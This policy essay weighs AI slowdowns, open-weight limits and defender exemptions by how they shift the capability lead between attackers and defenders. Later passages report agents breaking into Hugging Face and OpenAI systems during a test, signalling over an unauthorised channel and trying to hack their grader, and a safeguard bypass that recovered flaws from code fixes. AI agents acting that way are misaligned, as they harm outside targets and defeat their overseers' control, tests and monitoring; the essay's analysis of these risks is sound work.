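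Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a trap in which many developers want a slower pace but none can start alone. Governments could help them out of it, but the two that matter most, the US and China, have not been eager. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called a slowdown an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Chinese open-weight developers would therefore probably not choose to slow down, and the effect of American restraint would depend on how far they could advance on their own.

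### Limits on open-weight models

Holding back open-weight models is the most direct way to lengthen the defenders' lead. Suppose every new open-weight model came out three months later and closed developers carried on as before. After a year, attackers would be at 5 instead of 8, and defenders with closed models would be at 12. Defenders who relied on open models would also be at 5.

This would count as frontier restraint only if the open-weight model was among the most capable, but it is relevant to whether a slowdown would affect attackers. A government that slowed closed models and released open ones no faster than before could keep more of the defenders' lead than one that slowed only closed models.

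Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, rather than a ban on open-weight models. He acknowledges that the tests would need support from other countries, including China, to be fully effective, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models*. If only the United States required the tests, attackers could download a Chinese model that had not passed them.

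A test also has to be able to block a model's release. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz discusses the FRONTIER Act, a bill by the members of Congress Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would require safety plans and incident reports from large developers and create an emergency power to shut down models. He argues that no law can let everyone publish any open model they like and also deal with catastrophic hacking risks. A law that eventually allowed every release could still give defenders more time, but it couldn't keep a model that failed its tests away from attackers.

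Z.ai's two-week wait before publishing GLM-5.3's weights set attackers back by half a month on this scale. Axios reported that the company accepted it could not control what people did with the model afterwards. No later rule can recall those weights, so limits on open models can only affect which models attackers get next.

### Exemptions for defenders

A government could restrain frontier AI but let vetted defenders use or train stronger models. In the table, a six-month release delay with early access keeps defenders at 12 and holds attackers at 2 if open models can only follow frontier releases. If open models keep advancing regardless, attackers reach 8 and defenders keep the four-month lead they would have had anyway. Project Glasswing worked in a similar way, although it was one company's choice rather than a government's.

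An exemption for training would give defenders an even larger lead under a general stop. After a year, defenders would reach 12, while attackers would stay at 0, or reach 8 if work on open models continued. The exemption would also undo much of the stop, because somebody would still be building a more capable model, which could escape, deceive its developers or help to build the next one.

How serious this objection is depends on which danger restraint is meant to prevent. If the main worry is criminals getting access to strong models, an exemption weakens protection only slightly, as long as the vetting works and nobody steals the model. But vetting users does little to prevent developers from losing control of a model. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test at OpenAI, before any customer could misuse them.

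Theft could shift the advantage to attackers. If they stole an exempt defender's model after a year, they would match vetted defenders and could be 12 months ahead of everyone else under a general stop. Giving more defenders access protects more of them but makes it harder to guard against theft and misuse.

Developers also can't easily build a model that can only defend. In June, the US government ordered limits on Fable 5 after learning of a way around its safeguards. According to thezvi's *AI #173*, a user could ask the model to fix some code, then work out the original flaw from the fix. Mowshowitz argues that a model skilled enough to write secure code also knows how to attack insecure code. Zhuo and colleagues' plan to train separate models for repair might reduce this problem, but it also begins with a dangerous model trained to attack.

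Narrower exemptions would carry less risk. Under a limit on training, developers could still let vetted defenders use today's models with fewer refusals, or pay for harnesses and engineers that make those models more useful. This would help with investigations like Hugging Face's without creating a more capable model. But defenders wouldn't learn in advance what next year's open-weight models could do. If only open-weight developers kept training stronger models, this lack of warning would be the strongest argument for letting a few closely watched teams do so too.

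### Intrusions by developers' own agents

Frontier development can harm defenders as well as help them. It produced the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and also got into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the actions against Hugging Face. It cautioned that the amount and complexity of the data limited its analysis, Diario TI reports.

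Nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets. According to Amodei, they also sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. He accepts that nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But he fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He says other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less serious incidents.

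Escaped models are particularly hard for outsiders to match because developers test models before releasing them. Suppose a company starts testing each model two months before release. After a year without restraint, an escaped model would be at 14, while a defender with the best public model would be at 12 and one with an open-weight model would be at 8. Public access to frontier models can't put defenders ahead of an escaped model that hasn't been released yet.

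Limits on training would keep such intruders from becoming more capable. Delaying releases would not, and it could make the mismatch worse. If developers kept training but released each model six months later, the escaped model would still be at 14, while the best public model would be at 6. If only open-weight developers kept training, their models could cause the same kind of accident, but at 8 instead of 14.

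Amodei's botnet is a prediction, and so far people such as the PaperCut attacker have done more harm than escaped agents. Developers may also be able to prevent many escapes by isolating tests properly and monitoring the agents, without slowing their training. OpenAI began using isolated test environments and wider monitoring for Astra in August, and staff said they were slowing research to improve security.

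OpenAI also paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". If he is right, some of the training that gives defenders stronger models also exposes defenders to intruders that those models may not be able to stop.
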